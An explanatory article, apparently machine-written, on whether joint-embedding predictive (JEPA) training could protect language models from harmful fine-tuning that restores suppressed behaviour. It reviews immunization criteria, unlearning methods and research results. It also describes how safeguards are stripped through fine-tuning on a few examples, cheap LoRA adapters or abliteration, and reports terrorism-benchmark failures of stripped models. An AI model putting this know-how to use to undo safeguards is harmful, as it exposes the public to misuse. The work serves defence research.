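# Joint-embedding predictive training as a defence against restoring harmful behaviour in language models

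## Why removed behaviour can return after fine-tuning

Joint-embedding predictive training teaches a neural network to predict the internal representation of one piece of data from that of another. In harmful fine-tuning, someone trains a finished language model a little further, which can often restore behaviour that its developer tried to remove. No published experiment seems to have tested the training method as a defence against harmful fine-tuning, but there is reason to consider them together because both concern the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and producing an answer.

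A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the token's hidden state or representation. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to predict the next token. Its weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine how it computes each hidden state from those in the layer below. The model keeps its weights from one text to the next but computes new hidden states for each text.

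Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term broadly to cover updates to all the weights, updates to a small add-on such as a LoRA adapter (a compact set of extra weights that leaves the originals frozen), and the training that developers use to make a model safe. So a developer who teaches a model to refuse and an attacker who teaches it to comply perform the same operation on different data.

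Suppose a leaked repair manual for a fictional safe, the Marlow 7, ended up in a model's training text, and the model can now recite the four steps that open the safe without its code. The developer has two obvious remedies. One is safety training, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it politely declines to explain how to open someone else's Marlow 7. The other is unlearning, which is training meant to remove specified knowledge or behaviour from a model. It requires a forget set (passages from the manual) and a retain set (ordinary text about locks, plumbing and everything else, on which the model should stay as good as before). A simple method raises the model's error on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. Afterwards, the model gives a muddled or wrong answer when asked how to open the safe.

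### Willingness, knowledge and tendency

Safety training targets how readily a model answers, while unlearning targets what it is able to say. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, similarly distinguishes capability, which limits the help a model could give, from disposition, which determines how much of that help a given user gets.

A defender may also worry about a broader harmful tendency, such as a general willingness to help thieves. A model with this tendency would answer the Marlow 7 question and also help with bicycle locks and forged cheques. Patching the Marlow question would not remove the tendency. The closest term in the survey by Li and colleagues is "safety alignment drift", a marked departure from the model's original safety policy after further fine-tuning. This drift can appear without a special trigger phrase. The term is broader than a harmful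 tendency because it also covers models that start refusing innocent requests.

An attacker needs different training data to restore a model's willingness to answer harmful questions than to restore its knowledge. To restore willingness, he can fine-tune on any harmful questions with compliant answers, even if none of them concern the topic he cares about. To restore knowledge that has been fully removed, he needs data that contains it, and if he already has that data, he has little use for the model. The difficult cases are in between, where a small part of the removed information, or general text about the topic, restores the rest.

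### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves what produces it in the weights. Removal also eliminates that from the weights, so restoring the behaviour takes about as much training as teaching it from scratch.

A simplified hidden state with only two numbers shows the difference between suppressing the Marlow procedure and removing it. The first number measures how much of the procedure is present, and the second measures how strongly the question resembles one the model should refuse. Before any safety training, the question produces (5, 0), and the later layers turn the high first number into the four steps. Safety training makes the earlier layers add 4 to the second number, and makes the later layers write a refusal whenever that number exceeds 2. The question now produces (5, 4). Because the 5 remains, an attacker with, say, twenty examples of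 compliance only has to push the 4 back down. If the developer had removed the procedure, the question would produce (0, 0), and the attacker would have to rebuild the 5 from the manual, with perhaps the two thousand examples it originally took.

The suppressed model and the other model both give zero correct procedures when asked a hundred Marlow questions each. The wording of their wrong answers doesn't distinguish them either, because an unlearning method can leave the 5 in place and train the later layers to output nonsense. A tester with access to the weights could search for the 5, but real hidden states have thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the same information can sit in several layers at once. Retraining does distinguish the two models, which is why researchers judge unlearning by how much of the lost accuracy an attacker can recover.

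There is decent evidence that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful behaviour rather than removing it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) collects several relevant studies. Lee and colleagues found that the components that produce toxic text were still present in GPT2-medium, a small and old model, after safety training. The training had shifted the model's internal activations by a roughly constant amount, and shifting them back restored the toxicity, much as in the two-number example. Jain and colleagues located the effect of fine-tuning in a thin "wrapper" around capabilities deeper in the network. Wei and colleagues found that removing as little as 1% of the neurons most responsible for safe behaviour fully restored compliance with harmful instructions. They also tried freezing those neurons so that an attacker's fine-tuning could not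 alter them, but this did not stop the attacks.

### Who runs the retraining

How much a defender can do about this depends on who controls the training. When a developer releases a model's weights, or a thief takes them, the attacker controls every part of the training, including the data, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the training objective and even the architecture. The developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release.

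In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The provider therefore has easier defences available, such as filtering the uploads, altering the training procedure or testing the finished model before anyone uses it. One such defence, security vectors, adds a removable set of parameters that already fit harmful examples well. Because the error on those examples is then low, training on them should change the underlying weights very little. The provider removes the extra parameters when training ends. An attacker who holds the weights would train without the extra parameters.

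Even a provider that controls training and filters out harmful data may not preserve a model's safeguards, because harmless-looking data can also remove them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* reviews studies that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4's safeguards with as few as 15 harmful examples, or with 100 harmless examples of following instructions. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues also found that benign samples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models.

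Fine-tuning a model with released weights is just as cheap. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a LoRA adapter, trained on a single graphics card for under $200, that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1%.

### What a defence has to achieve

An attacker with unlimited money can train a model from scratch, so no defence built into an existing model's weights can stop them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore frames the problem in terms of the attacker's budget. The attacker has harmful prompts X with target answers Y, and adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss L(M_θ(X), Y), which is large when the model M gives the target answers a low probability. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness f and a threshold φ, and the attack succeeds once f exceeds φ. The paper sets four criteria, called immunization conditions, for a defence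 against this attacker.

Resistance comes first. In its strong form, f stays at or below φ however many training steps the attacker takes. In its weak form, the attacker eventually gets past φ, but only after more steps than he can pay for. Further safety training fails badly as a way to achieve resistance, though it is the intuitive choice. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) further fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions. They then attacked it with 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at the lowest learning rate they tried. The model's average harmfulness score, as rated by a classifier, rose from 0.05 to 0.75. Without the extra training, the same attack raised the score from 0.05 to only 0.47.

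How quickly an attacker can restore harmful behaviour depends partly on how the loss on harmful data changes with the model's weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. One line of work tries to make the curvature of the loss so uneven that ordinary training makes slow progress. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) finds that this is insufficient by itself, because the attacker can still reduce the loss quickly if it is steep near the released weights. The paper proposes releasing the model with weights around which the loss is flatter.

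Stability means that the defended model stays about as good as before on harmless tasks. A defence can easily fail this requirement by destroying the model's abilities. In the *Representation Noising* experiments, a network with random weights scored a perfect 0.00 for harmfulness before the attack, but it couldn't do harmless tasks either. Gradient ascent alone, which raises the loss on harmful examples, carries a milder form of this risk. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues note that it can damage the model's general command of language, so they add a term that preserves performance on harmless text.

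That random network also gives some reason to doubt the classifier's scores. After the attack with 1,000 pairs, it scored 0.46, almost the same as the real model's 0.47, although it had started with no knowledge of language. Fine-tuning had taught it to mimic the harmful text in the dataset, and the classifier scored the imitation. A high score shows that a model produces text of the harmful kind, but not whether its four steps would open a Marlow 7, which is what matters for a defence meant to remove knowledge.

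A defence generalizes if it is built with one set of harmful examples and still holds against an attacker who uses others. The defender rarely has the attacker's data, so a defence that works only on its own examples is of little use. In-domain generalization covers new examples of the same kind, such as Marlow questions the defender never wrote. Cross-domain generalization covers a different kind of harm, such as when the defender trained against toxic language and the attacker uses questions about crime. Representation noising, a defence that pushes the hidden states of harmful text towards random noise, does not achieve cross-domain generalization. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues claim protection against unseen types of harm only where these come from the same distribution as the data used to build the defence.

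Finally, trainability requires harmless fine-tuning to work about as quickly as it does on the undefended model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats this as optional, since an untrainable model is still protected, but gives a practical reason to want it. Users who cannot adapt the model to harmless tasks, such as a locksmiths' association that wants to use it for its own paperwork, have an innocent motive for undoing the defence.

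The paper's own demonstration fails on this count. It trained Llama 2 7B Chat to lower the loss on refusals and raise it on 300 harmful answers, then attacked the result. After 75 steps, GPT-4 rated the answers at 1.22 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model. Performance on ordinary web text held up, but the model could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. Its replies to harmful questions had also decayed into strings of stray words, which would get a low harmfulness rating anyway. A defence of the same form also failed under heavier attack. When Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tested it with 10,000 harmful examples, the classifier's score rose to between 0.70 and 0.77, about the same as for the undefended model.

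### Stripped models in 2026

Publicly available models are far from meeting these criteria, judging by tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that examines how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a July pilot of 27 models. Two were open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. For the second edition, in October, the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. All 13 models with their safeguards removed failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026).

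In the test described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, about three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored under 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. Comparing one model with and without its safeguards is more informative. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with them and about 3 without them. Removing a small model's safeguards takes minutes with free tools, and copies of popular models without safeguards tend to appear within three days of release.

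The technique, known as abliteration, finds the pattern in the weights by which a model recognises requests it should refuse, and cancels it without fine-tuning. In the two-number example, this amounts to deleting the second number by hand. The study is therefore evidence about willingness, and does not directly measure how quickly knowledge returns after unlearning. Still, a fall from 97 to 3 with no new training data is what one would expect if the safeguards had only ever suppressed the behaviour.

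The benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether a person could act on it, so its results should be treated with caution as evidence of harm. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that models stripped of their refusals can perform measurably worse than the originals. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because refusals also block useful work.

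A durable defence may still be possible, but this suggests it would have to change the hidden states that produce the harmful answer, since fine-tuning so easily removes a refusal added on top of them. A predictive objective acts on hidden states directly, by training the model to predict one from another. Can this training make the harmful behaviour hard to restore?

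## How a model is trained to predict representations

The predictive objective, or JEPA objective, is named after the joint-embedding predictive architecture, a general design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun set out in 2022. Researchers first used it on images: they hid part of a picture and trained a network to predict the hidden states of the missing part instead of its pixels. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) reports that LeCun objected to predicting pixels because a network then uses capacity on details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict.

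### Encoder, predictor, target and distance

The objective needs two views, which are two inputs that express the same content. For a language model these could be a plain-English description of a search pattern and the pattern itself. The encoder f, which is the network under training, turns the first view x into a hidden state f(x). The predictor g turns f(x) into a guess at the hidden state of the second view, y. The actual hidden state of y is the target, and it comes either from the same encoder or from a copy of it, written f̄. A distance D measures how far the guess is from the target:

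L_JEPA = D(g(f(x)), f̄(y))

Training lowers the average of this loss over many pairs by adjusting the weights of f and g.

D is usually the squared error or the cosine distance. The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Suppose the prediction is (0.8, 0.6) and the target is (1, 0). Both have length 1, so the cosine is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and the cosine distance is 0.2. The squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. Training can reduce either number by turning the prediction towards the target or the target towards the prediction, because the encoder affects both.

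In ordinary training, a language model instead assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The model has to predict whether the next word is "shut" or "closed" even when both would mean the same thing. With a loss for predicting representations, sentences that differ only in that word can have the same hidden state.

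Boukhari tested the effect of adding a predictive loss by training two small encoders on English Wikipedia. Both learned to fill in masked words, and one also learned to predict the hidden states of masked stretches of text. On a set of film reviews, a simple classifier recovered word-level information from the hidden states with 66% accuracy for the encoder trained with both losses and 75% for the one trained only to fill in words. The hidden states of the encoder with both losses were also spread out more evenly. Yet accuracy at judging whether a review was positive hardly differed (67.6% against 68.7%). A predictive loss can therefore change hidden states in ways that don't show up in task accuracy, although two small models trained for three passes through a modest corpus are weak evidence about larger ones.

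Contrastive learning also compares hidden states, but it uses mismatched pairs as well as matched ones. Training pulls the hidden state of a description towards that of its own search pattern and pushes it away from those of the patterns for other descriptions. The JEPA loss has no term that pushes hidden states apart.

Direct matching drops the predictor and minimises D(f(x), f(y)), so it trains both views towards the same hidden state. A predictor lets the two hidden states differ, as long as it can predict one from the other. If the description sits at (0, 1) and the pattern at (1, 0), direct matching gives a cosine distance of 1. A predictor that turns every vector a quarter-turn clockwise gives a distance of 0 without moving either hidden state. Representation noising also has no predictor, so results on it may not carry over to a JEPA objective.

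### Collapse

Suppose the encoder gives every text the hidden state (1, 0), and the predictor passes it on unchanged. The prediction then equals the target for every pair, so the loss in the example falls from 0.2 to 0, but the hidden state holds no information about the text. This failure is called collapse. It can also be partial, where hidden states differ only along a few directions. Researchers track collapse with the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary.

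One precaution is to stop the gradient at the target. The gradient measures how each weight affects the loss, and stopping it means treating the target as a constant. Training then changes the weights only to move the prediction (0.8, 0.6) towards the target (1, 0).

Many versions also compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each training step, the copy's weights θ̄ become τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ, where θ is the encoder's current weights. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) set τ to 0.996, so each step moved the copy's weights 0.4% of the way towards the encoder's. If the encoder's weights stayed fixed, the copy would cover half the distance to them in about 170 steps.

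These precautions make training steadier, but they don't rule out collapse. Dinh and Vo point out that both encoders can drift together towards using fewer and fewer directions, so that the target stays stable while becoming less informative.

Keeping the next-token loss also helps protect a language model from collapse. If the model in the example gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, its next-token loss is 0.69. Adding the predictive loss of 0.2 with equal weight gives a total of 0.89. If every hidden state at the last layer collapses to (1, 0), the predictive loss falls to zero, but the model must give the same next-token probabilities after every text, because it computes them from that hidden state. If four tokens are equally common, the best it can do is give each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Collapse therefore raises the total loss from 0.89 to 1.39, so training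 moves away from it.

Whether collapse lowers the total loss depends on how the two losses are weighted. If the predictive loss were multiplied by four, the total before collapse would be 0.69 + 0.8 = 1.49, and collapse would reduce it. A real model's representations contain far more than two numbers, so it can often make its predictions accurate without discarding what it needs to predict the next word.

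In *DLLM-JEPA*, Nam (2026) checked for collapse in an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The training used cosine distance, a separate predictor and a slowly updated target, and it kept the word-filling loss. Afterwards, the hidden states had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary) of 42 to 44, compared with 42 to 43 in the original model. That is low for hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, but the predictive term evidently hadn't reduced it.

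### LLM-JEPA and its predictor tokens

In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025) adapted the objective to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their typical training pair is a description such as "lines with the string dog before a number" and the corresponding regular expression, a compact notation for search patterns. They call the two views Text and Code, regardless of what the views contain.

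Training begins with the usual next-token loss, which teaches the model to write the expression when it reads the description. The model then processes the two views again, and the last-layer hidden state of each view's last token represents that view. Both views go into a single sequence, but a mask prevents the tokens of one from attending to those of the other. Without the mask, the expression's hidden state would already contain information about the description, and a good prediction would prove little.

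The model also serves as its own predictor. Huang and colleagues append k predictor tokens to the description. These tokens attend to the description as they pass through the layers, and the hidden state of the last one is the prediction. The encoder and the predictor therefore share all their weights. With k = 0, the description's own hidden state is the prediction, and the objective becomes direct matching.

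The complete loss is

L = L_next-token + λ × (1 − cos(prediction, target)),

where λ sets the weight of the predictive term. For the earlier example with λ = 2, it comes to 0.69 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.09.

LLM-JEPA has neither a stopped gradient nor a slowly updated target, as Dinh and Vo note in a comparison of the methods. Training can therefore move the target as well as the prediction, and the next-token loss has to prevent collapse on its own.

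The additional pass through the model roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but not for using the model afterwards. Huang and colleagues reduce the extra computation by leaving out the predictive term on a random share α of the training batches, so that training takes 2 − α times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest raising λ so that λ(1 − α) stays about constant. When they left out the term on three batches in four and raised λ from 1 to 4, the model reached 73.1% accuracy on regular expressions, compared with 64.0% when they used the term on every batch with the same amount of computation.

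### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, with and without the predictive term, and averaged five runs of each. The table covers most of their comparisons and gives the percentage of correct answers and the number of predictor tokens that worked best. The first dataset of regular expressions is NL-RX-SYNTH, and the second is NL-RX-TURK.

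| Model | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Regular expressions (SYNTH) | 57.3 | 71.5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Regular expressions (TURK) | 22.5 | 30.9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 32.4 | 36.4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Database queries (Spider) | 47.5 | 50.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Factual questions (NQ-Open) | 20.1 | 21.6 | 0 |
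| Llama 3.2 1B | Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 69.4 | 70.5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Regular expressions (SYNTH) | 74.6 | 77.2 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Regular expressions (SYNTH) | 33.7 | 43.1 | 4 |
| OpenELM 1.1B | Regular expressions (SYNTH) | 12.1 | 25.4 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Regular expressions (SYNTH) | 87.1 | 87.5 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Regular expressions (SYNTH) | 87.3 | 87.8 | 2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 44.3 | 45.0 | 0 |

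All of these figures measure accuracy on harmless tasks. Huang and colleagues did not test how the models respond to harmful requests, or whether later fine-tuning could restore behaviour that training had removed.

The tuning procedure also somewhat favours LLM-JEPA. The researchers first chose the best of four learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning, then kept that rate and searched twenty combinations of k and λ for LLM-JEPA. Picking the best of twenty might explain a gain of half a point, as with the OLMo models, but a gain of 14 points is too large to come from that alone. An audit in 2026 found no accuracy gain.

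The gain on regular expressions doesn't depend on a finely tuned λ. With Llama 3.2 1B and no predictor token, λ = 0.01 raised accuracy from 57.3% to 66.8%, and λ = 1 raised it to 70.4%. Reducing the weight of the next-token loss to a tenth of its normal value lowered accuracy to 45.8%, and reducing it to a hundredth lowered accuracy to 1.4%. Without that loss, the model produced only empty output. On the factual questions, by contrast, λ = 1,024 gave the best result, so the balance that a model tolerates evidently varies widely between tasks.

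To test whether next-token training alone would produce the same hidden states, Huang and colleagues recorded the predictive loss during ordinary fine-tuning without training on it. The loss stayed flat, whereas it fell under LLM-JEPA. The two models had almost identical next-token losses throughout, but accuracy reached 52% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LLM-JEPA.

Other versions of the objective did worse on the same task. Putting the predictor token before the description instead of after it gave 68.1%, and predicting the description from the expression gave 65.7%. Averaged squared error came close to cosine distance, at 70.6%, but plain Euclidean distance gave only 2.2%, possibly because it is a much larger number for long vectors and so outweighs the next-token loss at the same λ. A contrastive loss gave 34.4%, well below ordinary fine-tuning.

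The evidence for predictor tokens is much weaker. In four of the comparisons in the table, the best setting was k = 0. On regular expressions with Llama 3.2 1B, one predictor token gave 71.5% and none gave 70.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The large gain there comes from bringing the two views' hidden states together, and a predictor token adds little to it. *DLLM-JEPA*, which uses a separate predictor network, offers some evidence that a predictor helps. Dinh and Vo report that removing the network lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 44.9% to 43.2% with no worked examples, and from 61.3% to 44.4% with four.

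Predictor tokens affect the hidden states. Huang and colleagues subtracted the expressions' hidden states from the descriptions' and measured the size of the difference along its hundred largest directions. The average was 311 in the original model, 95 after training with one predictor token and 17 after training with none. This is consistent with a predictor letting the two views remain different, while direct matching pushes them together.

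Huang and colleagues also measured how well a single linear map could turn the descriptions' hidden states into those of the expressions. The error was 3,953 in the original model, 3,035 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 4 after LLM-JEPA. They interpret this as a near-linear relation between the views, which may explain the better accuracy. But the error is absolute, so it would also fall if the hidden states became smaller or more alike, and it would be zero under complete collapse. The next-token loss only requires the hidden states to keep information that the next token depends on. The token after a finished expression is always an end marker, so the hidden state at that point could in principle become the same for every expression without increasing that loss.

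In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used the predictive term only in the first stage of training. They trained a model from scratch on groups of five paraphrases, with each version predicting the next, and then fine-tuned it without the term to classify reviews. Its accuracy was 57.8% on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, against 56.6% for a model that had never been trained with the term, and 27.2% against 26.5% on Yelp reviews. A small advantage therefore survived ordinary fine-tuning, but the task was harmless and the fine-tuning was not intended to remove that advantage.

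### Predictions that average over alternatives

A prediction is a single vector, even when several targets are possible. Suppose that after a given context the target is (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Under squared error the best guess is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which has an error of 0.5 in either case. Guessing (1, 0) every time would give an error of 0 or 2, and so 1 on average. In general, the expected error has two parts:

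expected error = (distance from the guess to the average target)² + variance of the targets.

A better predictor can reduce only the distance between its prediction and the average of the possible targets. The variance of those targets remains unless the encoder makes them more alike, which is a step towards collapse.

Dinh and Vo argue that predicting representations suits images much better than text. The pixels around a missing patch of sky leave few possibilities for what was there. After "The locksmith opened the", the missing word could be "safe", "door", "window" or "letter", and the average of their hidden states may not correspond to any of them. A next-token model avoids the problem because it can give each word its own probability.

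Dinh and Vo trained an image model on 100,000 images and a text model on 100,000 sentences. Each model learned to predict the hidden states of masked parts of its input, with a stopped gradient, a slowly updated target and no next-token loss. The text model's hidden states soon stopped becoming more predictable from the context, although they still varied about as much as the image model's (an effective rank of 4.66, against 4.7 to 4.85). At step 9,340, the loss on unseen sentences rose sharply. The effective rank on those sentences later fell to 1.57, and nearly all hidden states came to point in the same direction. The same pattern appeared in five runs on different samples of text, while the image model remained stable.

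A text model was then trained in the same way on three million sentences, and its hidden states were used for other tasks. It scored 50.0% at telling positive from negative film reviews and 33.3% on a task with three possible answers, both no better than guessing. BERT, an older model that learned to fill in masked words, scored 81.9% and 59.7% after training on the same amount of text.

The image and text models also differed in size and internal design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of language. The study's tests of BYOL, another method that predicts hidden states with the help of a slowly updated target, provide a better control. When Dinh and Vo masked words in both views, BYOL scored 50.2% on the film reviews. When they instead replaced some words in one view with plausible alternatives, which leaves less to guess, it scored 61.8%. Both tests used the same method and language,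 so ambiguity seems to cause much of the damage.

LLM-JEPA uses cosine distance, which still favours an average. For targets of length 1, the guess with the lowest expected loss points in the direction of their average. In the example that is (0.71, 0.71), which has a loss of 0.29 whichever target occurs. LLM-JEPA largely avoids the problem because of its data. A description of a search pattern largely determines the pattern, and the next-token loss still handles the choice of individual tokens. In HellaSwag, the first view is the start of a passage and the second is its continuation, so many more targets are plausible. The gain there was only about one point, which is consistent with averaging, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

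### Different hidden states with the same loss

Many different sets of hidden states can give perfect predictions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Social-JEPA* for vision models with a separate predictor. Suppose an encoder f and a predictor g have zero loss, and let A be any invertible matrix, which is a linear change of coordinates that can be undone. If we replace the encoder's output f(x) with Af(x), and replace the predictor with one that undoes A, applies g and then applies A again, the new prediction and target are each A times the old ones. Since the old ones were equal, the new ones are too, and the loss is still zero.

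In practice, the freedom may be mostly linear. Zhang and colleagues trained vision models separately on different views of the same scenes. They could then translate one model's hidden states into the other's fairly accurately with a single matrix.

LLM-JEPA has no separate predictor to adjust, but the argument still applies to its predictive term. The prediction and the target are both last-layer hidden states of the same model, so a change of coordinates in that layer multiplies both by A. If they pointed in the same direction before the change, they still do after it. This holds with or without predictor tokens, though a given network may not be able to produce every such change.

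The next-token loss constrains a model's hidden states but does not determine them uniquely. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state, number by number, with that token's output vector and adding the results. A hidden state of (2, 1) and an output vector of (1, 0) give a score of 2. So do (4, 1) and (0.5, 0), because halving one number makes up for doubling the other. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that if two models give identical next-token probabilities for every text, a linear map connects their last-layer hidden states, at least for the part of the hidden state that affects the probabilities. A matching map connects their output vectors.

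A developer who froze the output vectors would remove most of this freedom. If the vectors are varied enough to cover every direction, each set of next-token probabilities corresponds to exactly one last-layer hidden state. The theorem doesn't cover the layers below. The model that represents the Marlow 7 procedure as (5, 0) in some middle layer could instead represent it as (0, 5), read the second number rather than the first, and give the same answers. A low predictive loss at the last layer is therefore weak evidence of how the layers below store a procedure.

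### Low loss and wrong answers

A low predictive loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, tracked LLM-JEPA's answers on 2,000 test descriptions of regular expressions during training. The model kept making mistakes after its predictive loss levelled off, even on examples where the cosine between the two views was close to 1. From one checkpoint to the next, 8.85% of its correct answers became wrong. Pu and colleagues also found that LLM-JEPA delays overfitting, the drop in accuracy that can occur when training continues for too long, but doesn't prevent it. Huang and colleagues had reported that LLM-JEPA resists overfitting.

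The proposed remedy, ER-JEPA, stores earlier training pairs and reuses some of them at each step, with both the next-token loss and the predictive loss. With equal computation, Llama 3.2 1B reached 83.7% accuracy on the regular expressions when trained with ER-JEPA, compared with 68.8% with LLM-JEPA. The share of correct answers that became wrong fell to 6.65%. The more accurate model had slightly lower cosine similarity between the hidden states of the views, so closer agreement between them did not go with better answers here.

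The stored pairs probably explain only a small part of the improvement. In a control experiment, Pu and colleagues applied the additional loss to the current batch instead of stored pairs, and accuracy still reached 81.2%. The best version with stored pairs, which chose them at random, reached 85.0%. All these results come from one small model, and the control used only one dataset.

### The need for paired text

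Like LLM-JEPA, ER-JEPA needs paired text. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) identifies this as LLM-JEPA's main limitation, because most text doesn't come with a second version of the same content. Huang and colleagues extended the idea of a pair to a question and its answer, or the start of a passage and its continuation, but these are less like two views of the same thing. For images, a developer can make a second view by cropping or masking the first. Huang and colleagues would like an equivalent for text but do not offer one. *DLLM-JEPA* makes both views from a single text by masking different amounts of it, a method that suits a diffusion model.

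Semantic Tube Prediction, a later method by Huang and colleagues, does not use pairs. As Yuan (2026) describes it in *Semantic Step Prediction*, the method takes the hidden states at three points in one text, h_s, h_r and h_t, and adds the loss 1 − cos(h_r − h_s, h_t − h_r). The loss is zero when the hidden state moves in the same direction from the first point to the second as from the second to the third, so training straightens the path that hidden states follow through a text. The method is more a relative of the JEPA objective than a version of it, because it has no second view and no predictor.

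Yuan applied the loss to a 1.5-billion-parameter model for mathematics. When the three points were random tokens, the model solved 66.9% of a set of problems, compared with 73.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the points were the ends of consecutive reasoning steps, accuracy matched ordinary fine-tuning at 73.0%, and a straight-line forecast of the next step's hidden state had an error 168 times smaller than in the original model. However, the smoothness of the path could not be used to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones.

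## How the predictive objective could serve as a defence

No published experiment appears to have tested a JEPA objective against a relearning attack, which is fine-tuning meant to restore what a defence suppressed or removed. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, includes seven defences that a developer can apply during safety training. One simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model until it stays safe afterwards. Another uses a contrastive loss to cluster the hidden states of harmful requests. None of the seven trains a model to predict one hidden state from another. Any account of how a JEPA objective might work as a defence is therefore speculative, including the three illustrative designs compared here.

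The nearest published method is Align-then-Unlearn, which uses a predictor to remove knowledge of a concept.

### Align-then-Unlearn

Unlearning methods usually target the exact tokens of the forget set, so the model may still answer when someone rephrases the question. *Align-then-Unlearn* (Spohn, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the underlying concept instead. It attaches a small network, the prediction head, to the language model. At each token, the head takes the hidden states so far and predicts a single vector that represents the meaning of the next few tokens.

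The target for this prediction comes from MPNet, a separate text encoder that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. If a passage begins "Water boils at 100", the head takes the hidden state for "Water" and is trained to predict MPNet's vector for "boils at 100". The first phase of training adjusts only the head, to reduce the cosine distance between its prediction and MPNet's vector.

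The second phase freezes the head and changes the language model. The developer describes the unwanted concept in a few words, such as "Stephen King" or, for the leaked manual, "opening a Marlow 7 safe without its code". MPNet turns the description into a vector e. If ê is the head's prediction, the loss is

L_unlearn = max(0, cos(ê, e) − τ),

where τ is a threshold. With a cosine of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the loss is 0.5, and training changes the model so that the head no longer expects text about opening the safe. Once the cosine falls to 0.3, the loss is zero and training has no further effect on that prediction.

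The cosine can fall that far before the model has forgotten much, because the model only has to change its hidden states enough that a fixed head predicts poorly. Spohn and colleagues found that one round of unlearning was often too little for this reason, so they alternate between the two phases. The head trains again on the altered model to find any remaining traces of the concept, and then the model trains against the new head. If this continued until even the best possible head failed, the hidden states would contain nothing from which a head could predict the concept. Spohn and colleagues advise stopping earlier, because the model would also lose information it needs for related concepts.

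They tested the method on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, using RWKU, a benchmark that measures how well a method removes knowledge of famous people. The table gives percentages of correct answers, averaged over 15 people. Adversarial prompts are questions written to get round the unlearning. Negative preference optimisation resembles gradient ascent but makes smaller updates as the model forgets. Each Align-then-Unlearn row shows the first checkpoint at which average accuracy on the three kinds of forget question was below the percentage given after the method's name.

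| Method | Forget: fill in the blank | Forget: questions | Forget: adversarial prompts | Related: questions | Related: fill in the blank | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1 | 47.4 | 55.8 | 61.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.8 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 64.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 22.5 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 64.2 |
| Align-then-Unlearn, 50% | 36.3 | 40.5 | 48.8 | 64.4 | 55.8 | 64.2 |
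| Align-then-Unlearn, 35% | 24.1 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 56.4 | 51.3 | 64.8 |
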